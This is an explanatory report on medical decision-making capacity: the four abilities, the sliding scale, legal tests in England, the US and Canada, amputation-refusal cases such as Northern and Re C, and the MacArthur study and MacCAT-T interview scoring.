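# Decision-making capacity and the sliding scale: how able must a person be to approve a risky decision?

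## Consent, capacity and the four abilities

Decision-making capacity, or capacity, is the ability to make a particular decision well enough that other people should respect it. The concept is used mainly in medicine and medical law. Patients may accept or refuse the treatment a doctor offers unless they lack capacity, in which case someone else has to choose for them. Doctors routinely decided for their patients until the doctrine of informed consent took hold in the second half of the twentieth century, after which someone had to work out which patients could decide for themselves.

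Some writers use "competence" for a judge's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's, but the psychiatrist Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, points out that neither doctors nor lawyers stick to the distinction. This report uses "capacity" for both, except in quotations and titles.

### What makes consent valid

Many health professionals think of informed consent as a checklist with four items: the person has capacity, someone has disclosed the relevant information, the person has understood it, and the choice, whether yes or no, is voluntary (Hawkins and Charland, *Decision-Making Capacity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Without valid consent, a substantial treatment is normally impermissible, however much good it would do, and a doctor who goes ahead may be sued for negligence or battery.

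Disclosure normally covers the patient's condition, the nature and purpose of the treatment, and the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives, including doing nothing. Nobody can disclose everything, so the law needs a rule about what to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own priorities, even if they are unusual. American, English and Welsh courts have moved away from the professional rule.

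The checklist includes understanding twice, once as an ability that is part of capacity and once as a separate condition that the person actually understood. An adult with full capacity can still sign a form she has not understood. Volunteers for clinical trials often overestimate how much they will benefit and miss the fact that they may receive a placebo, and philosophers disagree about whether such consent is valid. Some hold that the volunteer has authorised nothing, since she did not know what she was agreeing to. Others think her consent is valid if the researcher gave her a fair and clear explanation. On an intermediate view, consent is valid as long as the person knows that she understands poorly and prefers to go ahead anyway. The dispute matters most where the risks are too complicated for anyone to explain well.

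Pressure from someone other than the doctor can also make consent involuntary. If a patient offers a kidney only because her family is forcing her, the surgeon has strong reason not to rely on her agreement.

Assessors can wrongly conclude that a person has capacity (a false positive), leaving someone vulnerable to face the consequences of a choice she could not really make. They can also make the opposite error, a false negative, and deny an able person the power to run her own life.

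Partly for that reason, a finding of incapacity should not lead straight to a surrogate, the person who decides on the patient's behalf. Appelbaum advises doctors to look first for causes they can treat, such as fever, low oxygen or sedation. Fear can also be a cause, and having a trusted friend in the room may calm it. Where possible, he recommends assessing the patient on at least two occasions before concluding that the patient lacks capacity. If capacity does not return, doctors turn to the patient's advance directive if there is one, and otherwise usually to the family. Many American states set the order in which relatives are chosen, with the spouse first and adult children next. In an emergency, a doctor may treat the patient on the presumption that a reasonable person would have agreed.

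In England and Wales the standard is the person's best interests. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, ask whether capacity is likely to return, and encourage the person to take part as far as practicable. So a patient's wishes still carry some weight even when she no longer has the final say. Hawkins and Charland add a practical reason for restraint: treatment may not work on someone who resists it, and a patient with a chronic mental illness, who will probably need care again, may stop trusting the people who provide it.

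### The four abilities

Most accounts of capacity now include four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. An invented case shows how they differ. A retired bus driver has an irregular heartbeat that raises her risk of a stroke. Her doctor recommends a daily blood thinner, which lowers that risk but makes a serious bleed more likely. She can take it or live with the higher risk of stroke.

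*Understanding* is the ability to comprehend the information. The doctor asks her to explain in her own words what is wrong, what the pill is for, what harm it might do and what might happen without it. If she says that clots can form in her heart and reach her brain, that the pill helps to prevent this, and that she would bleed more if she fell, that is enough. She doesn't need to know how the drug acts on the blood. In *Constructing Competence*, a survey of American cases and statutes, Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996) deliberately define this ability narrowly, so that it covers the concepts in the disclosure but not whether the patient thinks they apply to her.

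*Appreciation* requires her to accept that the information is true of her own situation. To assess this, Appelbaum suggests asking the patient what she believes is wrong with her, whether she thinks she needs treatment, and why she thinks the doctor recommended this one. If she repeats the explanation perfectly but says the heart tracing belongs to another woman, because the clinic swaps results to get at her pension, she understands the information but does not appreciate it.

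A patient can disagree with a doctor and still appreciate his situation. Berg and colleagues say this of a man who accepts that he hears voices and wants medicine to stop them, but rejects the label of schizophrenia. A patient can also have a delusion and still have capacity. In *In re Milton*, an Ohio case of 1987, a woman with cancer of the uterus refused treatment because she trusted in faith healing. She also believed, wrongly, that an evangelist who claimed to heal was her husband. The court separated this delusion from her religious belief and found that she had capacity, since she accepted that she was ill and would probably die without treatment. Berg and colleagues admit that courts have trouble telling delusion from religion and tend to side with religion when in doubt.

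*Reasoning* is the ability to draw a conclusion from the facts and one's own priorities. The doctor asks the bus driver how she decided. Suppose she answers that her sister died of a bleed, that she dreads bleeding more than a stroke, and that she will therefore go without the pill. Her conclusion follows from what she cares about, so she passes, even if the doctor disagrees with her choice. If she instead says that avoiding a stroke matters more to her than anything, that the pill is the best way to avoid one, and that this is why she refuses it, her conclusion doesn't follow from her reasons. For Berg and colleagues, a patient may reason from any premise, even a false one, provided the conclusion follows. A false belief about her own illness will usually show up in the assessment of appreciation. Berg and colleagues also found that reasoning is the ability legal standards include least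 often and the hardest to turn into a test.

*Expressing a choice* is the least demanding of the four abilities. The patient has to settle on an answer, communicate it by speech, a nod or a blink, and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. A stroke patient who cannot move at all may have the other three abilities intact but have no way to tell anyone what he has decided. A patient whose delirium makes her reverse her answer every hour also lacks this ability.

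The four abilities are harder to separate in practice. *Mental capacity* (2017), a review from the Royal College of Psychiatrists, finds that the standards for reasoning overlap heavily with those for appreciation. It also finds that many impulsive or "gut" decisions by healthy people would fail a strict test of reasoning, which suggests that assessors could find fault with almost anyone's thinking if they looked hard enough.

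### From five tests to four abilities

The list of four abilities grew out of a messier set of five tests then in use, which Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977) described in *Tests of Competency to Consent to Treatment*. An assessor might ask only whether the patient indicated a choice, whether the outcome of the choice was "reasonable", whether the patient chose for "rational" reasons, whether the patient was able to understand, or whether the patient actually understood. Roth and his colleagues found that the circumstances in which competency was questioned determined which elements people stressed, and they called the hope for a single test "a search for a Holy Grail".

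The reasonable-outcome test is flawed because doctors recommend what they think reasonable, so a patient who disagrees with them risks failing it. *Mental capacity* notes that it becomes a test of the clinician's rationality as much as the patient's. In *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment*, Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) drew from legal standards a list that omits this test and contains the four abilities in roughly their present form. Grisso and Appelbaum then worked the model out in detail in their 1998 book. Expressing a choice, which could once have sufficed, became a minimum requirement, so a patient who can do so may still lack capacity on other grounds. They also developed an interview, the MacCAT-T, that scores all four abilities.

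Legislatures and courts have not adopted the model uniformly. Some American standards that Berg and colleagues examined require only expressing a choice and understanding, others add appreciation, and others require all four abilities. In England and Wales a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Some researchers take "use" to cover appreciation and "weigh" to cover reasoning, though Hawkins and Charland report no consensus.

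The English test also has a condition that is not part of the four abilities: a person lacks capacity only if she is unable to decide *because of* an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy adult who can understand almost none of a two-hundred-page document therefore does not lack capacity under the Act.

### Most adults pass, one decision at a time

The law presumes that an adult has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must assume it until someone establishes the contrary, and the Utah Code's *Presumption of capacity* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes the same presumption. The presumption reflects a constraint that Hawkins and Charland call inclusivity, which requires any account of capacity to recognize that most ordinary adults have it most of the time. Societies let adults make nearly all their own choices, including harmful ones, so an account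 that disqualified a large share of adults would be wrong for that reason alone.

Inclusivity helps determine how much each ability demands. Some philosophers want appreciation to include a sense of what it would feel like to live with each outcome. Psychologists have found that most people predict such feelings badly, so far too many would fail this requirement. The standard for reasoning remains vague for the same reason.

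The share of people who lack capacity varies a good deal between groups. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents. Clinicians who presume capacity also miss some patients who lack it. Appelbaum describes a study of 302 acutely ill inpatients in which as many as 48% lacked capacity, and the clinical team had noticed only about a quarter of them.

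Capacity is also decision-relative, meaning that assessors judge it for one decision at one time. The bus driver might be able to decide about a blood thinner but not to choose between three kinds of heart surgery. She might be able to decide about the blood thinner in the morning but not in the evening, when a sedative has made her drowsy. Clinicians therefore no longer accept the Mini-Mental State Examination as a test of capacity. This short test, in which patients say where they are and count backwards by sevens, is too general to settle whether someone can make a particular decision.

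Fogal and Schwan address this with a distinction from the philosophy of action between a *general* ability, which is what a person can do if given the opportunity, and a *specific* ability, which is what she can do here and now. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who has the general ability to golf but can't golf while he is in his office. Opportunities also vary in quality. Someone who is short of sleep and has a flat ball can still kick it, but with more effort and worse results. Similarly, rest, time and freedom from distraction don't change a patient's general abilities, but they do change what she can do with them today. Situational capacity is a convenient name for what an able person can do in the moment, given the time, attention and workload.

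A patient may do badly because of her general abilities or because of the conditions in which she is asked to use them, and the conditions are often easier to fix. Under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. A patient who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as understanding the information, and one who can retain it only briefly may still have capacity.

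All these abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on capacity must be yes or no, because either the patient or someone else has the final say over the blood thinner. Someone must therefore set a threshold, and no fact about the mind determines how much ability is enough. Appelbaum thinks the threshold should ideally reflect a society's judgment about how to balance respect for a patient's autonomy against protection from a bad decision, and he would count only patients at the very bottom of the range of performance as lacking capacity.

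Under the sliding scale, or risk-relative standard, the riskier the decision, the more ability an assessor requires before the person counts as having capacity. A patient may therefore have capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, which is a large part of why the view remains in dispute.

### Unusual values

The last working assumption is that having unusual values does not amount to incapacity. The Mental Capacity Act forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision, and clinicians now take this principle for granted. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may have capacity, and so may a patient who stops dialysis because she finds life on it unbearable. To stay neutral about values, assessors usually judge how a person reaches a decision and set aside what she decides. A diagnosis does not establish incapacity by itself either,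 so assessors have to show that the illness is impairing the person's ability to make this particular decision.

Some cases cast doubt on the assumption. Culver and Gert, two early critics, described a severely depressed patient who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it had helped her before and nothing else had worked. Her refusal followed from what she cared about most at that moment. They still thought it irrational enough to override, and proposed asking how most reasonable people would judge the choice. Hawkins and Charland reply that this standard gives too little protection to people with unpopular values, like the dialysis patient. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the frightened patient's refusal should be overridden.

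Anorexia is a harder case still. Tan, Hope, Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia and gave them the MacCAT-T. All scored very well, about the same as healthy people. Yet they told the interviewers that thinness mattered more to them than family, work or life itself, and most meant to go on losing weight. The researchers suggested that such values are pathological because the disorder causes them. But doctors define anorexia partly by the desire for extreme thinness, so naming the illness as the cause explains very little, and the proposal could disqualify every patient with the diagnosis.

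Later work by Hope and colleagues looks more promising. They compare the patient's feeling of being fat to the sight of a stick half in water, which looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. On reflection she knows she is dangerously thin, but when she has to choose about treatment she acts on the feeling. If that is right, a patient can have all four abilities and her decision can still go wrong. However, nobody has yet explained how an assessor would tell such a patient from one who simply wants something unusual.

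## Two patients who refused amputation

Mary Northern and a man known in the English courts as Mr C both had gangrene and refused the amputation that their surgeons thought would save their lives. In 1978 a Tennessee court found that Northern lacked capacity, although her psychiatrist thought her generally sane. Mr C had paranoid schizophrenia, but an English judge found in 1993 that he had capacity. Neither patient fully believed the doctors, so both rulings depend on appreciation.

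### Mary Northern

Northern was 72 and lived in Nashville. NZPA's *Woman loses amputation fight*, a news agency report from the time, describes an unheated house she shared with six cats. She got frostbite in both feet, then burned them while trying to warm them at an open fire. Police took her to hospital, where doctors found gangrene and told her both feet had to be amputated.

When she refused, the state's Department of Human Services asked a court for authority to consent on her behalf. Her court-appointed representative answered that she had a good memory, conversed intelligently and felt that she was recovering. John Griffin, a psychiatrist, agreed that she was generally lucid. But she tended to think her feet were black from soot or dirt, and she would not consider the possibility that she needed the operation to survive. Griffin concluded that she was unable to make this one decision.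 He said he would have thought her able to make it if she had appreciated the danger and still refused.

Appeal judges then visited her in intensive care. Their opinion, *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (Tennessee Court of Appeals, 1978), describes how she looked at her dead, shrivelled feet and would not accept that anything was wrong with them. The doctors put her chance of survival at 5 to 10% without amputation and about 50% with it. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered "possibly" and never stated her preference more clearly.

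The judges found that she lacked capacity, but only on the subject of her feet, amputation and death. They compared her to a blind person, who can feel the shape of a small object but cannot observe the shape of a cloud. Northern wanted to live and to keep her feet. The judges thought she avoided choosing between them by denying that she had to, and they called this denial a delusion. They said they would have honoured a clear statement that she preferred death, however unreasonable other people found it.

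Their order allowed a state official to consent to the amputation, but only after both her surgeons certified that she needed it immediately. The surgeons never operated, because complications had made surgery more dangerous. Northern died on 1 May 1978, when a clot from the gangrenous tissue reached a vital organ.

Philosophers use a version of the case to distinguish understanding from appreciation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a confused woman with dementia can repeat her surgeons' opinion, yet she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. But the judges' record of the actual case contains no diagnosis of dementia, and Northern mostly refused to discuss what her doctors thought, so it is hard to tell how much of it she understood. The judges never settled whether she was unable or unwilling to face the facts.

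Abernethy (1984), in *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency*, questioned how the evaluators had reached their finding and proposed a much more demanding standard for declaring a patient unable to refuse treatment. Evaluators would have to show "generalized incompetence", with clear evidence that the patient cannot absorb information even on emotionally neutral subjects and cannot make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. Under this standard, Northern would almost certainly have kept her right to refuse. The proposal has some appeal, since a frightened person may refuse to talk about death without having lost any ability. But it abandons the idea that capacity is decision-relative, and doctors could not override a refusal by a patient whose only delusion concerned the limb that was killing him.

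### Mr C

Mr C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, after stabbing a woman he had once lived with. He still had some delusions, including that he was "a great doctor", according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*.

In September 1993 a surgeon found that Mr C's leg was badly infected and gave him at best a 15% chance of survival without amputation below the knee. Mr C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, reports that the surgeon booked the amputation in the hope that Mr C would change his mind, but would not go ahead without his unequivocal consent. Mr C did agree to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue. It succeeded, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital still refused to promise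 never to amputate, so he applied for an injunction.

Mr C's own psychiatrist thought he could not make the decision. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, rejected her evidence partly because nobody had told her how far the smaller operation had reduced the risk. An outside psychiatrist testified that Mr C could take in and retain the information, and that his delusions had not led him to blame the hospital for the condition of his leg. But he also thought that Mr C did not really believe the information and could not evaluate it. The psychiatrist could not tell whether Mr C's disbelief that he might soon die came from schizophrenia, ordinary conviction or both. The surgeon saw nothing odd in the refusal. Many of his patients had refused to lose a limb, and amputation carried a 15% risk of death.

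Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it. He was satisfied that Mr C had understood and retained the information, that "in his own way he believes it", and that he had reached a clear choice. The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) reported that the injunction prevented the hospital from amputating then or later without Mr C's written consent.

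Thorpe did not explain what it means to believe something in one's own way, and the expert he preferred had come close to saying the opposite. The most charitable reading is that Mr C accepted that his leg was diseased, since he let surgeons cut away the dead tissue, and doubted only their forecast. A sane patient may doubt a forecast, and by the time of the hearing his doubts looked fairly sound. The Tennessee judges had drawn a similar distinction. They conceded that the odds of survival were the doctors' opinions, not facts, but it was a fact that the doctors held those opinions, and Northern would not acknowledge even that. Mr C had also named the two outcomes and chosen between them, as the judges had hoped Northern would.

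### Disbelief and disagreement

A patient can refuse an amputation while accepting everything the doctors tell her. Appelbaum gives the example of a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who declines surgery because, she says, she has lived long enough. *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2020) is a volunteer observer's account of a hearing about another patient, Mr Smith. He, by contrast, did not think he had gangrene, so he would not have thought a surgeon's explanation of it applied to him. He had severe paranoid schizophrenia and believed that a former neighbour was causing the pain in his blackened foot with a gadget.

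Religious refusals are harder to classify. A Christian Scientist may believe that only prayer heals, and clinicians are supposed to respect that belief even if they are sure it is false. So a false belief is not by itself a failure of appreciation. Assessors usually ask whether the patient disbelieves the doctor because of an illness or because of a faith or conviction. *Christian Science and Competence to Make Treatment Choices* discusses a psychiatric patient for whom the cause was uncertain, because his assessors had to ask whether he had chosen the religion while he had capacity or only while he was ill.

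An earlier refusal can sometimes resolve the uncertainty. One of the Tennessee judges cited *In re Yetter*, a 1973 Pennsylvania case about a woman who had developed delusional reasons for refusing surgery. She had first refused it while she still had capacity, and the delusions were not her main reason. The court let her refusal stand.

Often, though, nobody can establish the cause, as Mr C's expert admitted. The reasoning can also be circular. Griffin found Northern sane on other subjects, so his main evidence for a "psychotic mechanism" seems to have been the same denial that the mechanism was supposed to explain.

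It may help to consider what the patient denies as well as why. Northern denied the condition of feet that she could see and smell. Mr C doubted a prediction, and a Christian Scientist disagrees with doctors about what heals. The harder it is for a patient to check a belief herself, the weaker the case for treating her disagreement as a lost ability. This fits the two amputation rulings better than asking what caused the belief, but some cases are still hard. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and gangrene in her fingers and toes, who opposed surgery and asked the doctors to delay it. Her request rested on a mistaken belief about tissue that was already dead, though any patient might reasonably ask for more time.

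### Must a patient accept that he is ill?

In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada split six to three over a patient who disagreed with his psychiatrists about what was wrong with him. Scott Starson had bipolar disorder and a strong interest in physics. He acknowledged that he had mental health problems but did not regard them as an illness, and he refused medication because he feared it would diminish his thinking. His doctors found him incapable of deciding, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, which reviews such findings, agreed. The lower courts overturned the Board's decision.

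Under the Ontario statute, which the law firm Harper Grey quotes, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information and "able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences" of a decision. Justice Major, writing for the majority, emphasised ability, because a patient who fails to show appreciation may still be capable of it. He might be too angry to cooperate, for instance, or his doctors might have explained the treatment badly. He also doesn't have to accept the diagnosis, as long as he recognises that he has the symptoms. The majority ruled for Starson. It thought that the Board, which had written of its sadness at his devastated life, had drifted into deciding what would be best for him.

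Chief Justice McLachlin dissented, though she agreed that Starson's best interests were not the issue. She reasoned that a patient may understand an illness in general but be unable to see that he has it, in which case he cannot appreciate what treatment might do for him. According to the Global Health & Human Rights Database, the dissenters would have judged Starson's ability by his actual behaviour, including his delusions and his refusal to acknowledge any benefit from the medication.

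The dissenters have a point, since nobody can observe an ability except through what a person says and does. If a patient keeps failing to grasp something after several good explanations, inability becomes the most likely reason. The majority's rule matters most when the evidence is weaker, because without it a psychiatrist could treat any disagreement with the diagnosis as a symptom of the illness. The rule would also have made the finding against Northern harder to defend, because the Tennessee judges wrote that she "cannot or will not comprehend the facts", and on Justice Major's reading a patient who can comprehend the facts but will not keeps the right to decide.

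### The wording of the Mental Capacity Act

Under the English test, in section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can make a decision only if they can understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information, and communicate their decision. The table compares this test with Thorpe's stages and the Ontario statute.

| Ability | Thorpe in *Re C* | Ontario | Mental Capacity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
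| Understanding | Take in and retain | Understand | Understand, retain |
| Appreciation | Believe | Appreciate consequences | Use or weigh |
| Reasoning | Weigh | Part of "appreciate", if anywhere | Use or weigh |
| Expressing a choice | No separate stage | No separate requirement | Communicate |

Section 3 does not include Thorpe's word "believe", so an assessor who thinks that an illness makes a patient disbelieve the doctors has to fit the problem under another heading. "Use or weigh" seems the natural one, because a patient cannot use a fact that he does not accept. Mr Smith might have recited everything his surgeon knew about gangrene, but he could not have used it to decide about a foot that he thought his neighbour was controlling.

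Failing this test does not automatically mean that a patient's foot will be amputated. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a 73-year-old man with schizophrenia and a severely infected leg. He had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for years. His illness left him without capacity, and without amputation he might have died within days. But he told the judge that he was not afraid of death and did not want the operation even if he was going to die. Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015) reports that Mr Justice Jackson ruled that forcing the amputation on him would not be in his best interests. Doctors would have had to sedate him before and after the surgery, and the missing foot would have constantly reminded him that they had ignored his wishes.

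### Refusing without comparing the options

Mr B avoided amputation because a judge decided that this was best for him. In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021) argue that some patients who fail the usual tests of capacity should have the authority to refuse for themselves.

Their example is Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia and kidney disease who has refused food and medicine for five days. With dialysis and artificial feeding, she would probably live to leave hospital. She cannot say what the catheter in her chest is for, and her doctors find that she lacks capacity. She tells them she wants no more procedures or tubes, wants to go home, and "just wants to die". Her daughter consents to treatment, but the staff can give it only by sedating and restraining Mrs P, who later dislodges her feeding tube.

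On the standard account, a patient must understand and compare all the options, including having no treatment. Navin and colleagues agree that Mrs P cannot do this, but they describe two other ways a patient can have the capacity to refuse. In a *burdens-based* refusal, every available treatment involves something the patient rejects so strongly that no foreseeable benefit could outweigh it. In a *goals-based* refusal, treatment would defeat the patient's overriding goal, such as letting a disease take its course. The patient still uses all four abilities in both kinds of refusal, but on a much simpler problem. If Mrs P will not accept another tube under any circumstances, she doesn't need to know how one kind of feeding tube differs from another.

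People often make decisions like this outside hospitals. Someone who can't bear the upheaval of moving can turn down every house on the market without viewing any, and someone committed to celibacy can refuse every potential partner without knowing anything about them.

Navin and colleagues require the patient to give the same reason consistently and to understand in a general way how serious the consequences could be. Nobody may be coercing her, and the refusal must not result from delusion or mental illness. Because she has already shown serious cognitive deficits, clinicians should also look for evidence that her goal or objection really overrides everything else. This evidence could come from what she says now, what she said in the past, or how she has lived. If she meets the conditions, her refusal has the same authority as anyone else's, even if she will die. Navin and colleagues apply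 this argument only to refusals and leave open whether it could extend to consent.

Mr C's remark about living with one foot sounds like a burdens-based refusal. The proposal would not have helped Northern, who never said she valued her feet above her life and did not accept that her life was in danger.

Navin and colleagues expect opposition from people who think that a rational person keeps every goal open to revision. They reply that dietary laws and moral prohibitions have long served as fixed points in reasonable lives. A more practical objection is that Mrs P may be unable to form any idea of what treatment could do for her, and she needs one before she can hold that no benefit would be worth another tube. The reluctant house-mover and the celibate could compare their options if they wanted to, and they can change their minds next year. It is also unclear whether going home is a settled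 goal for Mrs P or whether she expects to be well once she gets there. And since refusals that result from mental illness don't count, assessors would again have to determine whether illness caused the refusal, which Mr C's expert could not do.

Other critics doubt that capacity should settle the matter. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, describe a severely depressed man who is starving himself and refuses electroconvulsive therapy. He understands his situation and appreciates that he will die, so by their definition he is fully competent. They would still override his refusal, even if dying is his overriding goal, because his death would bring no compensating benefit to him or anyone else. Navin and colleagues could exclude this man too, on the grounds that depression gave him the goal, but then their judgment would depend on the goal's origin rather than its strength.

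Culver and Gert's approach might still protect Mrs P without introducing a new kind of capacity. If a patient lacks capacity but her refusal is not seriously irrational, they would let a surrogate overrule it only if she clearly would have consented had she understood. Wanting to be free of tubes and restraints is at least an intelligible reason to refuse treatment, so her daughter would need grounds for thinking that Mrs P herself would have chosen the treatment.

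## The MacArthur study and the MacCAT-T interview

The psychiatrists who examined Mary Northern and Mr C had no widely accepted interview to guide them, so each had to decide what to ask and how much an odd answer should count. In the 1990s Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who had developed the model of the four abilities, tried to give such judgments a firmer basis. They tested the abilities of several hundred people in a study funded by the MacArthur Foundation, then turned their research tests into the MacCAT-T, an interview short enough to use on a hospital ward.

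### Testing the abilities

*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) compared 249 hospital patients with 249 healthy people. Of the patients, 75 had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 92 had major depression and 82 had heart disease. The researchers matched each patient with someone from the same area of the same gender and race and of similar age, education and occupation. They saw most of the patients within a few days of admission, often before medication could have had much effect.

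To test understanding, an interviewer read the patient five paragraphs about her disorder, a treatment, its benefits and risks, and an alternative, then asked her to explain them in her own words. The interviewer repeated the paragraphs one at a time, and after each one the patient explained it again and tried to recognise the correct information when she heard it.

To test appreciation, interviewers asked patients how far they agreed with statements about their illness and its treatment. Patients lost marks on the illness only for denying symptoms their doctors had recorded, and on treatment only for insisting that nothing could help them, even after the interviewer asked hypothetical questions designed to remove their reason for thinking so. The healthy participants skipped this test because they had no illness to acknowledge.

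To test reasoning, interviewers asked everyone to advise an imaginary patient who had to choose among three treatments. They noted whether people asked for more information, considered the consequences and compared the options. They also gave people short problems about probability and preferences. The advice showed whether a person could express a choice.

No natural cutoff separates impaired scores from adequate ones, so Grisso and Appelbaum set cutoffs by how rarely people scored below them. For understanding and reasoning, they chose scores that fewer than 5% of any healthy group fell below. For appreciation, they counted only extreme scores as impaired.

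| Share impaired | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Appreciation | 23% | 12% | 2% | Not tested |
| Reasoning | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| At least one of these | 52% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

The combined figure for the heart patients looks slightly wrong, since their separate figures add up to less than 10%. Nearly everyone could express a choice. Oddly, the healthy people matched with the schizophrenia group did worst, with 12% unable to settle on a treatment, compared with 3% of the schizophrenia group.

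About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any one test, but only 48% did so on all three. The other 52% failed at least one. That share would have been 28% if the same patients had failed every test, and about 75% if nobody had failed more than one. To a large extent, then, different patients failed different tests.

This matters because courts and legislatures differ in which abilities they require. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, a companion paper on the same groups, concludes that the choice of standard affects which patients count as impaired as well as how many. The results did not support some writers' view that a patient who passes a demanding standard will also pass the easier ones, so an assessor has to test each ability separately. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*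 (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reports that 5% of the depressed patients had impaired understanding, 12% had impaired understanding or reasoning, and 24% had impaired understanding, reasoning or appreciation. A depressed patient could therefore be several times more likely to fall short under a law that requires all the abilities than under one that requires only understanding.

Patients with schizophrenia who rejected treatment most often did so because they believed it was meant to harm them, while depressed patients most often thought they were "too sick" for anything to help.

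Grisso and Appelbaum think their figures understate the problem. At some hospitals, doctors asked them not to approach as many as 20% of the psychiatric patients, often because those patients were too disturbed. But an impaired score does not establish incapacity. They expected few people whom a court would find incapable to do well on all the tests, but they also expected many low scorers to keep their right to decide.

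Grisso and Appelbaum also noted that clinicians tend to question a patient's capacity only when she refuses treatment, which only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients do. Far more than 7% of the patients with schizophrenia had a serious impairment, so most of the impaired patients must have been agreeing to treatment without anyone checking whether they could decide. Sending all of them to court would have been slow and expensive, so Grisso and Appelbaum suggested explaining the treatment again to such patients, or asking an independent clinician to review their care.

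### How the interview works

The research tests were too long for everyday use, and they described standard or imaginary cases. In the MacCAT-T, the clinician prepares questions from the patient's notes, then discusses the patient's own illness and the treatment on offer. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013). *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* used a Brazilian version and gave 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one.

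The clinician starts by explaining the disorder, the treatment, and the treatment's benefits and risks. After each topic, he asks the patient to put it in her own words, and if she leaves something out, he can explain it again and ask again. Each topic is worth up to 2 points, so scores for understanding run from 0 to 6. A topic usually covers several facts, and the clinician averages the marks for them, so a patient can get a fractional score such as 4.5.

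To assess appreciation, the clinician asks the patient whether she believes that the diagnosis applies to her and whether the treatment might do her any good. Each answer earns up to 2 points, for a maximum of 4. She doesn't lose points just for disagreeing. The clinician asks for her reasons and judges whether they are plausible or badly distorted.

She then says which option she prefers and why. The clinician scores her reasoning out of 8, giving up to 2 points each for mentioning a consequence of an option, comparing the options, thinking of a consequence he hasn't mentioned, and making a choice that follows from her reasons. Finally, she states her decision, for up to 2 points.

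The MacCAT-T gives four separate scores, with no total and no pass mark. Bilanakis and colleagues point out that a total would be hard to interpret, since a very low score on one ability may be enough for incapacity however well the patient does on the others. Grisso and Appelbaum had already argued against any fixed cutoff because the ability a patient needs depends on the disorder, the treatments available and the likely consequences. Whether the required ability should depend on the consequences is the subject of the sliding-scale dispute.

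### One patient's scores

Suppose the retired bus driver with the irregular heartbeat takes the interview. She explains the clots, the pill and the danger of bleeding, and is vague only about how much the pill would help. She accepts the diagnosis but is certain that the pill won't work for her, because nothing has gone right since her husband died and nothing will now. She mentions that bleeding could put her in hospital, half-heartedly compares taking the pill with doing nothing, and says a little vaguely that she would worry about using her garden shears. She refuses the pill, which makes sense if it can't help her.

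A man with the same condition also takes the interview. He muddles two of the risks and compares the options clumsily. But he accepts that he is ill and that the pill might help him, and he decides to take it.

| Ability | Bus driver | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0–6) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Appreciation (0–4) | 2 | 4 |
| Reasoning (0–8) | 6 | 5 |
| Expressing a choice (0–2) | 2 | 2 |

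Both sets of scores add up to 15.5, yet most assessors would worry far more about the bus driver. She lost both points for appreciating the treatment, and that score itself depends on the clinician's judgment. If she had said that three earlier heart drugs had failed her, he could have called her doubt plausible and given her 2 points. He gave her 0 because he thought grief or depression was distorting her view of the future.

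He still has to decide whether that single 0 means she can't make the decision. It would help to know whether her notes mention depression, whether she talks the same way about everything else, and whether she would give the same answer next week. If she is depressed and the decision can wait, he could treat the depression and ask her again. Mr C's doubt that he might soon die would have been just as hard to score.

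### The research version

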